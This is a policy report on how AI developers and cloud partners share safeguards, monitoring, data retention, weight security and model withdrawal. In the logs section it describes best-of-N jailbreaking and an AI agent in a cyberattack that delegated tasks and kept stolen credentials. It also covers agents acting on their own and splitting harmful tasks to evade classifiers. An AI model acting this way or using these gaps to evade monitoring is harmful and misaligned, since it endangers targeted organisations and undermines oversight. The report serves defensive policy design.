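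The ministry has a point that distillation is common. Microsoft distilled its Phi models from GPT-4 and GPT-5, presumably with permission under its licence, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios has defended distillation that makes smaller, more efficient models, but condemned large-scale, covert distillation that aims to steal American technology. A contract should therefore forbid distillation without permission and list who has permission.

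#### Why a legitimate customer is harder to catch

The campaigns Anthropic described were spread over many accounts. The first averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account and the second a little over 1,100, so no single account had to look unusual. Anthropic could still look for signs of fraud, such as thousands of accounts that seemed to belong to the same people.

A large cloud customer doesn't need fake accounts to collect a model's answers in bulk. It has a signed contract and a good reason to send millions of requests, and the provider's sales team may want it to send more. If its engineers use GPT to write software all day, they build up a huge collection of prompts and good answers that could also be used to train a coding model. The misuse may happen months later on the customer's own computers, where neither Microsoft nor OpenAI can see it. Ford and Hawkins also note that Microsoft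 can't completely prevent customers from using OpenAI's models to help build their own.

OpenAI will find it especially hard to prove that an Azure customer trained a model on GPT's answers, because prompts and answers on Azure stay with Microsoft. If a Chinese company's model starts to sound like GPT, OpenAI can suspect that the company trained it on GPT's answers. But to find out whether those answers came from Azure, OpenAI needs Microsoft to search the records of a customer worth $1 billion a year. Technical detection can help, but the contract also has to require someone to investigate.

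Rules against building a "competing product" also leave a good deal unclear. A customer that trains its own AI might use GPT in several ways:

- It trains its model on GPT's answers. This is distillation, and most developers want to ban it.
- It asks GPT to grade its model's answers, and trains the model to get better grades. No answer from GPT need appear in the training data, but the customer's model still learns from GPT's judgement.
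- Its engineers use GPT to fix the software that trains its model. A ban on competing products might cover this, though a customer could reasonably regard it as ordinary programming.
- It uses GPT in a customer-service product that has nothing to do with training.

ByteDance's reported use for software development could fall under the third of these or have nothing to do with AI models. A contract that addressed each case would let Microsoft tell ByteDance in advance what it may do. It would also let OpenAI make a more specific complaint than one about distillation in general.

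For customers that train their own large models, the contract could require a signed promise not to train on the model's answers, a named person responsible for keeping that promise, and access to usage records for an independent investigator if the developer has good grounds for suspicion. The investigator would report only whether the customer broke the rule, so the developer would not see the customer's confidential prompts. Some customers would object, and a few might move to a cloud provider with looser terms. The developer can prevent that by putting the same clause in its contract with every partner.

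### Military use and the dispute with the Department of War

ByteDance could get from a partner what the developer would not sell it. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted something that Anthropic would not allow, either directly or through a partner.

The department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude had also reached classified government networks through Amazon's cloud and the software company Palantir. Anthropic insisted that the department not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

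Both positions have merit. The department answers to elected officials and the courts, and no military wants a supplier to object to a use in the middle of an operation. Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable to control weapons on their own. A use can also be lawful simply because legislators have not yet considered it, and Anthropic argued that surveillance law predates software that can assemble a profile of almost anyone from scattered, legally obtained records.

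On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all have large defence contracts. Taken literally, his announcement would have forced them to choose between those contracts and Anthropic, which depends on the three companies for computing power, sales and investment.

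The formal designation in March appeared to be narrower. Anthropic read it as covering only Claude's use in work for the department, and all three cloud companies acted on much the same reading. Microsoft announced that its lawyers had studied the designation and that Claude would remain available to customers other than the department. Google and Amazon kept Claude on sale for work unrelated to defence. The insurer from the earlier examples would have noticed no change, while a company making military software would have had to use another model for that work.

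Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two different statutes. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other statute. Another ruling followed in August, and a cloud company with defence customers should check what it covers before relying on either earlier order. Anthropic kept some government customers, including the public-sector security teams that use its models on Amazon's government cloud.

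The cloud companies could keep selling Claude partly because they could separate defence work from everything else. But many customers do both kinds of work. An aircraft manufacturer may use the same Azure account for airliners and fighter jets, and Microsoft can't easily tell which a prompt is about. A partner that expects such a dispute should have defence customers use separate accounts from the start. The contract should also let the partner suspend one group of customers without ending sales to the others, and state whether it still owes the developer any minimum payment during a suspension.

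The dispute also shows why flow-down matters for government customers. If an agency buys a model under a partner's own terms and they allow any lawful use, the developer's limits may not apply. A partner under pressure from its largest government customer would be tempted to offer such terms. The contract should state that only the developer can waive its usage policy, and only in writing, and that a waiver for one customer doesn't extend to others.

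### One customer, two models and four requests

Suppose a delivery company in Singapore wants a model to plan its routes. Its staff all work in Singapore, but it is wholly owned by a group headquartered in Shenzhen. To compare GPT with Claude, the company requests access to each model both directly from its developer and through a cloud provider.

**GPT from OpenAI.** The company's location is no obstacle, because OpenAI's published rule restricts access by place and Singapore is on its list of supported places. But the company must avoid paying with its parent's Chinese credit card, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that OpenAI blocks customers who use payment methods from outside the list. Even then, the company may not get an account. The Information reported that OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies, and OpenAI may count a Chinese-owned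 subsidiary as one of them.

When Microsoft sells GPT, it chooses customers under its own policy rather than OpenAI's list. Microsoft already sells GPT to ByteDance and Tencent, so it would probably accept an established delivery company in Singapore. The company would have to follow Microsoft's code of conduct.

Anthropic considers a customer's ownership as well as its location when deciding who may use Claude. In September 2025 it announced that it would not serve companies controlled from countries where it doesn't sell, such as China, wherever those companies operate. The rule includes any company that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country. The delivery company is wholly owned from Shenzhen, so Anthropic would refuse it.

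**Claude from a cloud partner.** Whether the company can get Claude depends on which service it chooses. Anthropic runs Claude on Azure and the Claude Platform on AWS, so it can apply its ownership rule there and would presumably refuse the company. On Bedrock and Google's own service, the partner decides whether to accept the customer. The partner must also refuse if its contract with Anthropic passes on the ownership rule. If the contract passes on only the list of forbidden uses, the company might get Claude, because planning delivery routes is harmless.

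| Request | Rule that decides | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, direct | OpenAI's country list and its own checks | Uncertain |
| GPT, on Azure | Microsoft's sales policy and code of conduct | Yes |
| Claude, direct | Anthropic's ownership rule | No |
| Claude, on a service Anthropic runs | Anthropic's ownership rule | No |
| Claude, on a service the partner runs | The partner's terms, and whether they include the ownership rule | Probably no |

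*Export law could lead to a refusal on any of these routes.*

Small changes in the facts can change the answer. If the company let engineers in Shenzhen use its OpenAI account, they would be accessing the API from an unsupported country, and OpenAI could close the account. If the parent sold 60 per cent of the company to investors in Singapore, its stake would fall below Anthropic's 50 per cent threshold. Anthropic might still refuse to serve the company, because the parent could keep control through special voting shares or a contract.

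A rule based on a customer's country is easy to check, but a company can often get around it by opening an office abroad. A rule based on ownership is harder to avoid, but someone has to trace the owners through holding companies and repeat the check when shares change hands. It also shuts out harmless businesses because of who owns them. A developer that wants its partners to apply an ownership rule should specify who traces the owners, how often, and what the partner must do if it learns that an existing customer has a new owner.

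## Comparing the safeguards on each route

Once a customer has access to a model, safeguards limit what the customer can do with it. Some are part of the model, so they are the same wherever the customer buys access. Others run on the host's servers and depend on who the host is and what its contract with the developer requires.

### What is in the weights and what runs around them

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. This training changes the weights, so a copy of the model on Bedrock should refuse much as the developer's own copy does. AWS warns its public-sector customers that built-in protections differ between model families, and even between versions in the same family. It also warns that these protections can't distinguish malicious intent from a legitimate need. For example, a model may refuse to help a police analyst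 who pastes in a threatening letter.

Fine-tuning can weaken these protections, so when a customer fine-tunes a model on Azure, Microsoft tests it for harmful answers and records whether it is fit to deploy.

The host adds the other layers, and can change them without touching the weights:

- Account checks establish who the customer is, ideally before it sends its first request.
- System instructions are text that the model receives ahead of the user's prompt. The company behind a chatbot writes them for that chatbot, while a customer that uses an API usually writes its own.
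- Filters check each prompt and answer and can block either. Many are classifiers, AI models that sort text into categories such as violence. AWS suggests that customers add input filters of their own.
- Abuse monitoring looks for suspicious patterns over many requests.
- Data retention gives the monitoring something to search. A host that keeps no prompts can check each request only as it arrives.
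- Human review means that an employee reads flagged content and decides whether the customer broke the rules.

A developer can use these layers to turn one model into two products. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share an underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic sells Fable widely and restricts Mythos to approved customers. The additional safeguards probably run outside the weights. If so, a cloud partner that hosts Fable has most of what it needs to run Mythos, and Anthropic depends on the partner to keep those safeguards on.

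### GPT from OpenAI and from Microsoft

Microsoft combines OpenAI's models on Azure with filters and abuse detection that it developed. The filters check prompts and answers in real time. The abuse detection looks for recurring signs of misuse and, if it finds them, may select a sample of the customer's prompts and answers for review. AI models review the sample first, and Microsoft employees then read it if necessary, but only with a manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the employees who review samples also work there.

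OpenAI takes no part in this. Microsoft promises customers that their prompts and answers are not available to OpenAI, and that the models on Azure do not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft's privacy documentation from May 2026 gives no retention period for the samples. A reply on the company's support forum, Microsoft Q&A (2025), gives a period of up to 30 days, but a forum reply is weaker evidence than a contract or an official policy.

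Microsoft lets customers who meet its criteria apply for "modified abuse monitoring", which switches off the storage and human review. AI models may still check these customers' requests as they come in, and if they detect severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit the customer's access or ask it to accept human review again. But Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review. This is a significant concern when a customer trains its own models and might be distilling GPT.

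On the direct route, OpenAI runs the service and can set its own safeguards. It faces the same problem of detecting patterns without records when customers have zero data retention, meaning the host does not keep their prompts or answers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI was testing with early customers in August. It looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the underlying text. The text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or is encrypted on OpenAI's servers with keys the customer controls. OpenAI would therefore learn something about misuse even by direct customers with zero data retention. Microsoft describes no equivalent signal from Azure to OpenAI.

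### Claude on four routes

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, which it calls "covered models", on every platform that offers them. These models include Fable and Mythos. The rule mainly affected organisations that had zero data retention. Anthropic already kept conversations from its consumer plans.

When a customer buys directly, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. In some cases, Anthropic could keep the data for up to two years, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*. The same rules apply to Claude Platform on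 AWS because Anthropic also runs that service.

Anthropic also reviews flagged content from Claude in Foundry, Microsoft's catalogue. For the version hosted on Azure, Anthropic stores this content on Azure but keeps classifier scores, identifiers and billing data on its own systems. The Azure-hosted version doesn't include Fable or Mythos. To use either model, a Foundry customer must let Anthropic process its prompts on Anthropic's infrastructure. A customer whose Azure subscription has zero retention must also open a separate subscription for these models.

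AWS runs the safeguards on Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of November 2026, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its own staff may review whatever its classifiers flag. Anthropic receives neither the prompts nor the answers. AWS also says that model developers have no access to the accounts from which Bedrock runs their models.

Bedrock customers have to opt in to data retention. AWS's *Data retention* explains that each customer chooses how much retention to allow and that each model has a minimum. A customer that allows none gets an error when it calls Fable 5. Whatever the customer's setting, AWS keeps nothing from models that permit zero retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8, so allowing human review for Fable doesn't expose the customer's other work. A customer can also block its staff from turning retention on.

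For the service Google manages, Anthropic says only that customers must enable retention to use covered models and that the data stays in Google's cloud. Google presumably reviews flagged content itself, as AWS does.

| | GPT, direct | GPT on Azure | Claude, direct | Claude on Bedrock | Claude on Google Cloud | Claude in Foundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default filters | OpenAI's own | Microsoft's, on prompts and answers | Anthropic's, including Fable's additional safeguards | Fable's additional safeguards, plus AWS's abuse detection | Fable's additional safeguards | Anthropic's, as on the direct route |
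| Who may switch them off | Unclear | Unclear; the thresholds are configurable | Unclear; approved customers can use Mythos instead | As on the direct route | Unclear | As on the direct route |
| Retention | None for some customers; storage under the customer's control in testing | Samples of suspicious traffic, probably for up to 30 days | All traffic, 30 days | All traffic, up to 30 days, in AWS | All traffic, 30 days, in Google's cloud | All traffic, 30 days |
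| Who reviews flagged content | Presumably OpenAI | AI models, then Microsoft staff | Approved Anthropic staff | AWS staff | Presumably Google staff | Anthropic staff |
| Does the developer see it? | Yes; only a signal in the system it is testing | No | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |

*Based mainly on company documentation from May to November 2026. The Claude columns describe Fable, for customers that have no exemption from retention. The Google column describes the service that Google manages.*

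### Which routes are stricter

Claude in Foundry has almost the same protections as Claude bought directly, because Anthropic operates both. On Azure, Microsoft therefore monitors customers' use of GPT, while Anthropic monitors their use of Claude. A customer that misuses both models might look only mildly suspicious to each company.

Safeguards can depend more on the model than on the cloud. For OpenAI's commercial models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, for up to 30 days, while for Fable 5 it keeps everything. GPT on Bedrock is therefore less protected against an attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. The classifiers may flag none of the steps, in which case AWS would have no record to search if it became suspicious later. Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock is even less protected in this respect, since AWS retains nothing, though Opus is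 also less capable and so less useful to an attacker.

AWS explains the stricter rule on Fable by saying that some developers require Amazon to conduct human review "as a condition of access to their models". This requirement is one of the few safety terms between a developer and a cloud partner that either company has made public. It also shows that a developer can get a partner to change how it runs its service, at least when the partner badly wants the model.

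Who can grant exemptions matters nearly as much as the default. On Azure, Microsoft decides which customers may avoid human review of their GPT traffic. On Bedrock, AWS evaluates requests for zero retention together with the developer, and Anthropic manages eligibility for Claude. Anthropic's approach is safer for a developer, because a partner's sales team has a reason to grant exemptions to large customers. A contract could let the partner handle the paperwork but require the developer's consent for each exemption, with a deadline so that the developer can't use delay to win the customer for itself.

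Stricter safeguards also have drawbacks. Filters interrupt legitimate work, and long retention puts confidential records at risk if someone breaks into the store. The contract should therefore set minimum safeguards for each model on every route and let partners add to them, rather than require every route to match the strictest one.

### How to test the routes

Documentation describes what a host intends to do. Measuring how much protection customers actually get would require sending the same prompts to the same model over several routes, and no published test appears to have done this.

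Comparing a developer's chatbot with its cloud partner's own chatbot can't fill this gap. The two may differ in their system instructions, how they search the web and even their underlying models, so any of these, rather than the cloud arrangement, could explain a difference in their answers.

A fair test would use one version of one model, with the default settings and the same system instructions on every route. The testers would send the prompts in random order during the same week, and the people scoring the answers would not know which route each came from. Distinguishing a failure rate of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent, by the usual statistical standards, takes about 2,300 prompts on each route.

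Even then, the results would cover only the model's training and the filters. To test abuse monitoring, the testers would have to stage a harmless mock attack across several days and accounts and measure how long each host took to react. Usage policies may forbid this, so the developer should get each partner's permission in the contract.

### The dispute over who sees the logs

Anthropic wants records because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's refusals. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a larger case from Anthropic's September threat report. An AI agent in an operation against roughly 50 organisations delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen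 credentials from one session to the next. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also mentions harm that isn't the customer's fault, caused by thieves who use a company's stolen credentials or by agents acting on their own.

Many Bedrock customers chose the service so that no AI developer would see their data. In the April 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS promised automated monitoring with no human review and no storage of prompts or answers. AWS might give developers anonymised figures from its classifiers, but nothing more.

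Under Anthropic's June rule, customers could use Fable 5 on Bedrock only by choosing a setting that sent their prompts and answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them (InfoQ, *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, 2026). Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher writing for Securosis, argued that Bedrock's entire value had been its position as "the neutral place between companies and model providers", and that without it Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

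The objections were practical as well as commercial. A company that lets Anthropic handle its data has to add Anthropic to its list of data processors, amend contracts and recheck its legal grounds for each use. American hospitals need a specific agreement with any company that handles patients' records, and those that had one with AWS did not necessarily have one with Anthropic. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand European customers' data from Anthropic, though this risk was not entirely new, because AWS is also American. PYMNTS relayed press reports that Microsoft, which sells Claude, limited its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention rule.

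Anthropic says it introduced data retention only to detect misuse and has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. Some critics confused this safety review with training. These limits reduce the commercial risk to customers, but they don't help a law firm that isn't allowed to show privileged documents to outsiders for any purpose.

The two companies also handled the launch badly. In June, Anthropic told Bedrock customers in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that retained data would stay in their AWS environment, while AWS told them the data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Security teams got no advance notice of the new setting, and Farris found that AWS had put the instructions for blocking it in a subsection of the documentation. AWS also recorded changes to the setting in a different log from ordinary Bedrock activity, so a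 customer's existing alarms could miss them. A contract can prevent most of this by requiring both companies to approve one description of the data flow and give affected customers several weeks' notice.

AWS withdrew the models from Bedrock after three days because of a US export control directive. By October, it had replaced the disputed arrangement with review by its own staff. It now says the old setting is a legacy option that no longer causes AWS to share anything.

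#### Keeping the logs but not sharing them

Review by AWS resolves most privacy objections from customers that already trust AWS. It also leaves Anthropic with less information. AWS can compare accounts within Bedrock, but if an attacker uses Bedrock for one step, Google for the next and Anthropic's own API for a third, each host sees only part of the evidence.

Data residency is a separate problem, because a prompt can cross a border even if nobody stores it. In July, InfoQ reported that Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, and quoted an anonymous consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, refused to use Claude there for that reason. As of late November, Anthropic still listed only worldwide and US processing on Foundry. On Bedrock, if a customer lets AWS send its requests to other regions, AWS also stores the retained prompts in the region that processes them.

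Anthropic's answer to these objections is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it announced in September 2026 after consulting more than 100 customers and opened as a public beta in November. It works in four steps:

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into cloud storage that the customer controls, under its own encryption keys.
2. An automated system searches recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or stolen credentials.
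3. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", a report that contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's security team collects the report and investigates.

Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud partner's can read the conversations. On Bedrock and the service Google manages, the partner runs the detection and keeps the data within its own cloud. Pogorelec reported in November that support for Foundry was still to come.

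Anthropic's design, which sends the report to the customer, suits an insurer whose agent has started to break into internal databases, because the insurer wants to stop the agent and its staff are already cleared to read the files. It is less suitable when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer then has a reason to ignore the report. Anthropic reduces this risk by offering the system only to eligible organisations. OpenAI's design is safer against a dishonest customer because it sends the safety signal to OpenAI. A contract could combine the two by sending the report to the customer and only its date, category and severity to the developer.

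Until the new system is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention, on Bedrock until 31 December 2026. During this transition, nobody can check for patterns across their past requests, although Anthropic had argued that models this capable require such checks. Anthropic may reasonably trust large banks more than unknown customers, but a thief who steals a bank's credentials also gets its exemption from retention.

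### How long it takes to notice a fault

Companies will notice problems later if they don't share their findings, even with good monitoring on every route. The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate the delay.

Suppose customers send a model 10 million requests a day, and one request in a million triggers a harmful fault, so there are 10 cases a day. The developer serves 60 per cent of the traffic directly, and two clouds serve 20 per cent each. Investigators need to see 20 cases before they recognise a pattern.

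| Who counts the cases | Cases a day | Days to reach 20 |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies together | 10 | 2 |
| The developer alone | 6 | About 3.3 |
| Each cloud alone | 2 | 10 |

*An invented example. Days = 20 ÷ cases a day.*

If the companies pool their reports and fix the fault as soon as they recognise it, 20 cases occur in total. If the developer works alone but warns both clouds on the day it notices, there are about 33. If each company waits for its own 20 cases and tells nobody, there are 60.

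These figures assume that the companies detect every case immediately. If they detect only one in four, the times become 8 days for all three together, about 13 for the developer alone and 40 for each cloud alone. A cloud that deletes its records after 30 days would lose its earliest cases before it had enough to see the pattern, unless it kept flagged content longer.

When a fault comes from one cloud's own filters, pooling cases helps the companies find the cause, because a fault that appears on only one route probably isn't in the model's weights. Pooling doesn't speed up detection of these faults, since the other companies have no cases to add.

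In this example, pooling saves the clouds eight days and the developer 1.3, so the developer may need less persuading to receive reports than to send them. The reports don't have to contain customers' prompts. The model's version, the type of fault, the time and the number of cases would be enough to start with, whether the companies exchange reports under their contract or through a wider incident-sharing scheme. In April, AWS reserved the right to share anonymised classifier figures with developers, but the November version of the same page no longer mentions this.

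## Protecting the weights and withdrawing a model

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the host's filters and monitoring, train away its refusals, and keep using it after the developer has withdrawn it everywhere else. A developer whose model runs on a cloud partner's service depends on the partner to protect the weights and to switch the model off if it turns out to be dangerous.

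### More copies in more hands

The engineers who maintain a partner's servers and the administrators who control its accounts are people the developer didn't hire and can't dismiss. Using a partner's machines also means making more copies of the weights. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists 27 AWS regions, or clusters of data centres, from which customers can call Claude. In most of them AWS may forward the request elsewhere, but in seven a customer can keep it within the region, so AWS must hold working copies of at least some Claude models in at least seven places, from Ohio to Melbourne.

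Amazon also competes with Anthropic. An engineer with legitimate access to Claude's weights could study the model's structure or test it without limits, while attracting less attention than an intruder would.

Still, the weights aren't necessarily safer with the developer. The large cloud companies have guarded other organisations' secrets for many years, and a young developer may be worse at it. Anthropic also trains Claude on Amazon's chips, so the weights would still be on Amazon's hardware if Anthropic took Claude off Bedrock. The main difference is that on Bedrock, Amazon also controls the accounts and software around the copy.

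### Who can read the weights and the prompts on Bedrock

AWS keeps one "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where it offers Bedrock. According to AWS, the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and copies a developer's inference and training software into them after the developer delivers a model. Developers don't have access to the accounts, so they can't see customers' prompts or Bedrock's logs.

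This separation protects customers from the developer, but it does much less to protect the developer from AWS, which owns the account that holds the copy. Both companies describe Bedrock's security as "zero operator access". AWS uses the phrase for a way of protecting data, with exceptions for particular models, and Anthropic uses it to explain that its own staff are locked out. Neither description covers which AWS employees, if any, could copy the weights.

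The contract needs a separate clause for the training software. AWS presumably uses this software to let customers fine-tune models, but training code can reveal methods that the developer has kept out of the licence. The clause should let the partner use the code only for that service.

### What encryption and isolation can stop

Encryption at rest scrambles the weights on disk, so a stolen disk or copied file is useless without the key. Poolside's *Bedrock privacy* describes this protection for the models the developer supplies through Bedrock. But the server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and anyone who controls the server at that point may be able to read them. Anyone who holds the key can read them at any time, so a developer should ask who holds it.

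An isolated account is a compartment with its own list of permitted users and programs. It keeps out other customers, other developers and most of the partner's employees, but it can't keep out the people who administer it. It also limits the damage if an intruder gets into a different part of the cloud.

Confidential computing is meant to deal with those administrators. Special hardware shields the program's memory while it runs, even from the people who operate the machine. In a typical design, the process has four steps:

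1. The partner starts a server and loads the agreed software.
2. The hardware produces a signed report that identifies the software, a step called attestation.
3. The developer's key service checks the report and releases the key only if nobody has altered the software.
4. The server decrypts the weights inside the shielded memory and runs the model.

This gives the developer some control over a machine it doesn't own. It can also help with a withdrawal, because the partner can't start new copies once the developer stops releasing keys. Copies already running continue until they restart or need a fresh key. Confidential computing does not protect against flaws in the chip, some kinds of physical tampering, or leaks through bugs in the approved software.

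A simpler measure is to limit how fast data can leave the servers. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A thief could copy it in about 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, but would need about 93 days at one megabit a second. Text answers are tiny by comparison, so a host can set a fairly tight limit without slowing customers down. A thief who controls many servers could copy a piece from each, so the limit has to cover all of them together.

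None of these measures prevents distillation, since a distiller needs only the model's answers.

### Security standards that reach the partner

Developers' safety frameworks set security standards for weights, but those standards may not cover a partner's systems. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required the company to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so anyone relying on it should check whether it still includes that requirement and whether it excludes any of the partner's staff from the threats it covers. Amazon's and Google's frameworks are a poor substitute because each was written mainly for the company's own models.

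A duty to document also binds only the developer. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has put off training its next model partly to improve "the security guarding its model weights". Anthropic's improvements won't protect the copies on Bedrock unless AWS makes the same improvements.

The contract should set a security standard for each class of model and let an independent auditor check that the partner meets it. It should also require the partner to report a break-in within hours and bar the partner's model-building teams from the accounts that hold the weights.

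### From a fault to a fix on every route

Suppose a developer discovers that a certain phrase makes its model help with break-ins to company networks. It has several ways to respond, roughly in order of severity:

1. **Notice.** The developer tells each partner's security team which versions have the fault, how to reproduce it and what it looks like in the logs. The contract should name a contact who answers at night, because an account manager may not see the message until Monday. (Legal deadlines for reporting incidents are a separate matter.)
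2. **An added filter.** A filter that catches the phrase is usually the quickest remedy because nobody has to change the weights. But a partner that runs its own filters has to install it.
3. **A patch.** The developer corrects the weights or the software that runs them, and every host replaces its copies.
4. **Suspension.** If attackers can get round the filter and the patch isn't ready, each host stops answering requests for the model.
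5. **Retirement.** The hosts withdraw the model for good and delete their copies, including backups and any versions that customers have fine-tuned.

The developer of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss can publish a warning and a better version, but it can't make anyone delete the old one.

#### A bug that reached three routes

A bug from 2025 shows how long the patch stage can take. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which made the answers worse. The bug began on 5 August, and a routine change on 29 August made it much more common. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September but had not finished rolling it out on Bedrock when it published the postmortem. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic unveils three infrastructure bugs behind Claude's performance issues* gives 18 September as the date that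 rollout finished.

| Route | Highest share of Sonnet 4 requests affected | Fix complete |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | 16%, in the worst hour | 16 September |
| Google Cloud | Less than 0.0004% | 16 September |
| Bedrock | 0.18% | 18 September |

Bedrock got the complete fix last, but only by two days. The fix took 12 days even on the direct route, so a developer that wants faster fixes should look at its own procedures as well as its partners'. Fixes are slow partly because Claude runs on three families of chips, made by Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and Anthropic has to check a change on all of them.

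This fault reduced quality, not safety, and affected few requests on Bedrock, so the companies had little reason to hurry. Anthropic can work faster. When a separate change put stray Thai and Chinese characters into English answers, Anthropic reversed it on the day it identified the problem, though that bug never reached the partners' clouds. Undoing a recent change is generally quicker than distributing a new one, so a contract should require each host to keep the previous safe version ready to run.

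Anthropic also found the bugs hard to diagnose because the symptoms differed between platforms and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. A developer's engineers may see even less on a service the partner runs. The notice clause should therefore require the partner to investigate when the developer reports a suspected fault, not only when the partner's customers complain.

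#### Who can switch the model off

AWS would have to carry out any suspension of a model on Bedrock. It withdrew Claude Fable 5 quickly in June, but that was after a government order. Whether AWS must act as quickly when Anthropic requests a suspension depends on a contract that neither company has published.

Anthropic has some influence over individual Bedrock customers. Anthropic says they can request up to 5 million input tokens and 500,000 output tokens a minute without its additional approval (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic apparently has to agree to anything higher, so it can stop a suspicious customer's usage from growing very large, but this doesn't let it cut off a customer below those limits.

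A suspension also has to cover every way customers can reach the model. Bedrock has two endpoints, the addresses where customers send requests. It serves the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on only one, and offers Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the other. If an order to "suspend Claude" reached only one team, some models could keep running. The contract should require the partner to keep a current list of the endpoints, regions and products that use each model, and to practise switching a model off.

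The insurer from the earlier examples would want to prepare for a suspension before its complaint summaries stop arriving. Anthropic's direct service offers server-side fallback, presumably by passing a failed request to another model. The Bedrock endpoint described in its guide lacks this feature, so customers there have to build their own. The partner will be reluctant to suspend a model if few customers have a fallback, so getting customers to prepare one is also a safety measure.

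### Retirement dates

A host usually retires an old model because few people use it, not because it is dangerous, and gives customers time to move. Retirement dates on Bedrock, like those on Google's cloud, can differ from Anthropic's, and AWS publishes them separately.

AWS's *Claude Mythos Preview* lists the model's launch date as 7 April 2026 and its end of life as no sooner than 7 April 2027. The second date is the earliest that Bedrock plans to retire the model, and Bedrock may keep it longer. It doesn't commit Anthropic to offering the model on its direct service until then. A fair comparison of Bedrock and the direct service has to use the same version of a model and distinguish fixed retirement dates from earliest possible ones.

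A minimum availability period helps customers but causes problems if the model proves dangerous before the period ends. The partner needs a safety exception in its customer terms, or it may fear claims for breach of contract when the developer asks it to withdraw the model early. The developer also needs protection if a partner keeps selling a model for a year after the developer has retired it, because someone still has to test the model against new attacks. The parties can make continued sale conditional on this testing and specify in their contract who pays for it.

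### Offering a restricted model through a cloud

Some models are too risky to sell to everyone but useful to a small group, such as people who defend computer networks. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced one in April, as part of Project Glasswing. The model could find serious weaknesses in software and show that an attacker could exploit them.

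Access went to organizations on an approved list ("allowlisted organizations"). According to Shree's blog post *AWS This Week*, which relays AWS's wording, Anthropic and AWS gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to open-source maintainers. Both companies seem to have influenced the list, but it is unclear whether each could veto a customer.

In June, a small group of customers who already had access to Mythos Preview received the restricted Claude Mythos 5 (AWS, 2026). Approval for one model therefore carried over to the next. This saves a hospital or bank from repeating checks it has already passed. It is less sensible if the new model has abilities that the old one lacked, so a contract should specify when customers need a new review.

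Anthropic now lists Mythos 5 and 5.1 as "verification required" and states that Amazon Bedrock sets the access criteria for each Claude model, so Amazon formally decides who qualifies on Bedrock. Anthropic may have a contractual right to approve the criteria or individual customers, but neither company has disclosed one. Anthropic can presumably refuse a customer directly in Microsoft's Foundry, where it runs Mythos on its own infrastructure.

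The approved list matters a lot because Mythos lacks Fable's additional safeguards. If AWS put the wrong account on the Mythos list, that customer would get the unfiltered model without anyone stealing the weights.

A thief could get the same result with an approved customer's password or key. Bedrock's long-term API keys can be created without an expiry date. AWS recommends long-term keys only for exploration, and a customer's administrators can block them. For a restricted model, the partner could accept only temporary credentials.

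AWS's *Claude Mythos 5* classifies the model as a "Beta Service", subject to the customer's agreement with AWS, the AWS Service Terms and the model's own licence. Cloud companies usually keep the right to end a beta at short notice, so the label is useful for a restricted release if the developer can require the partner to exercise that right.

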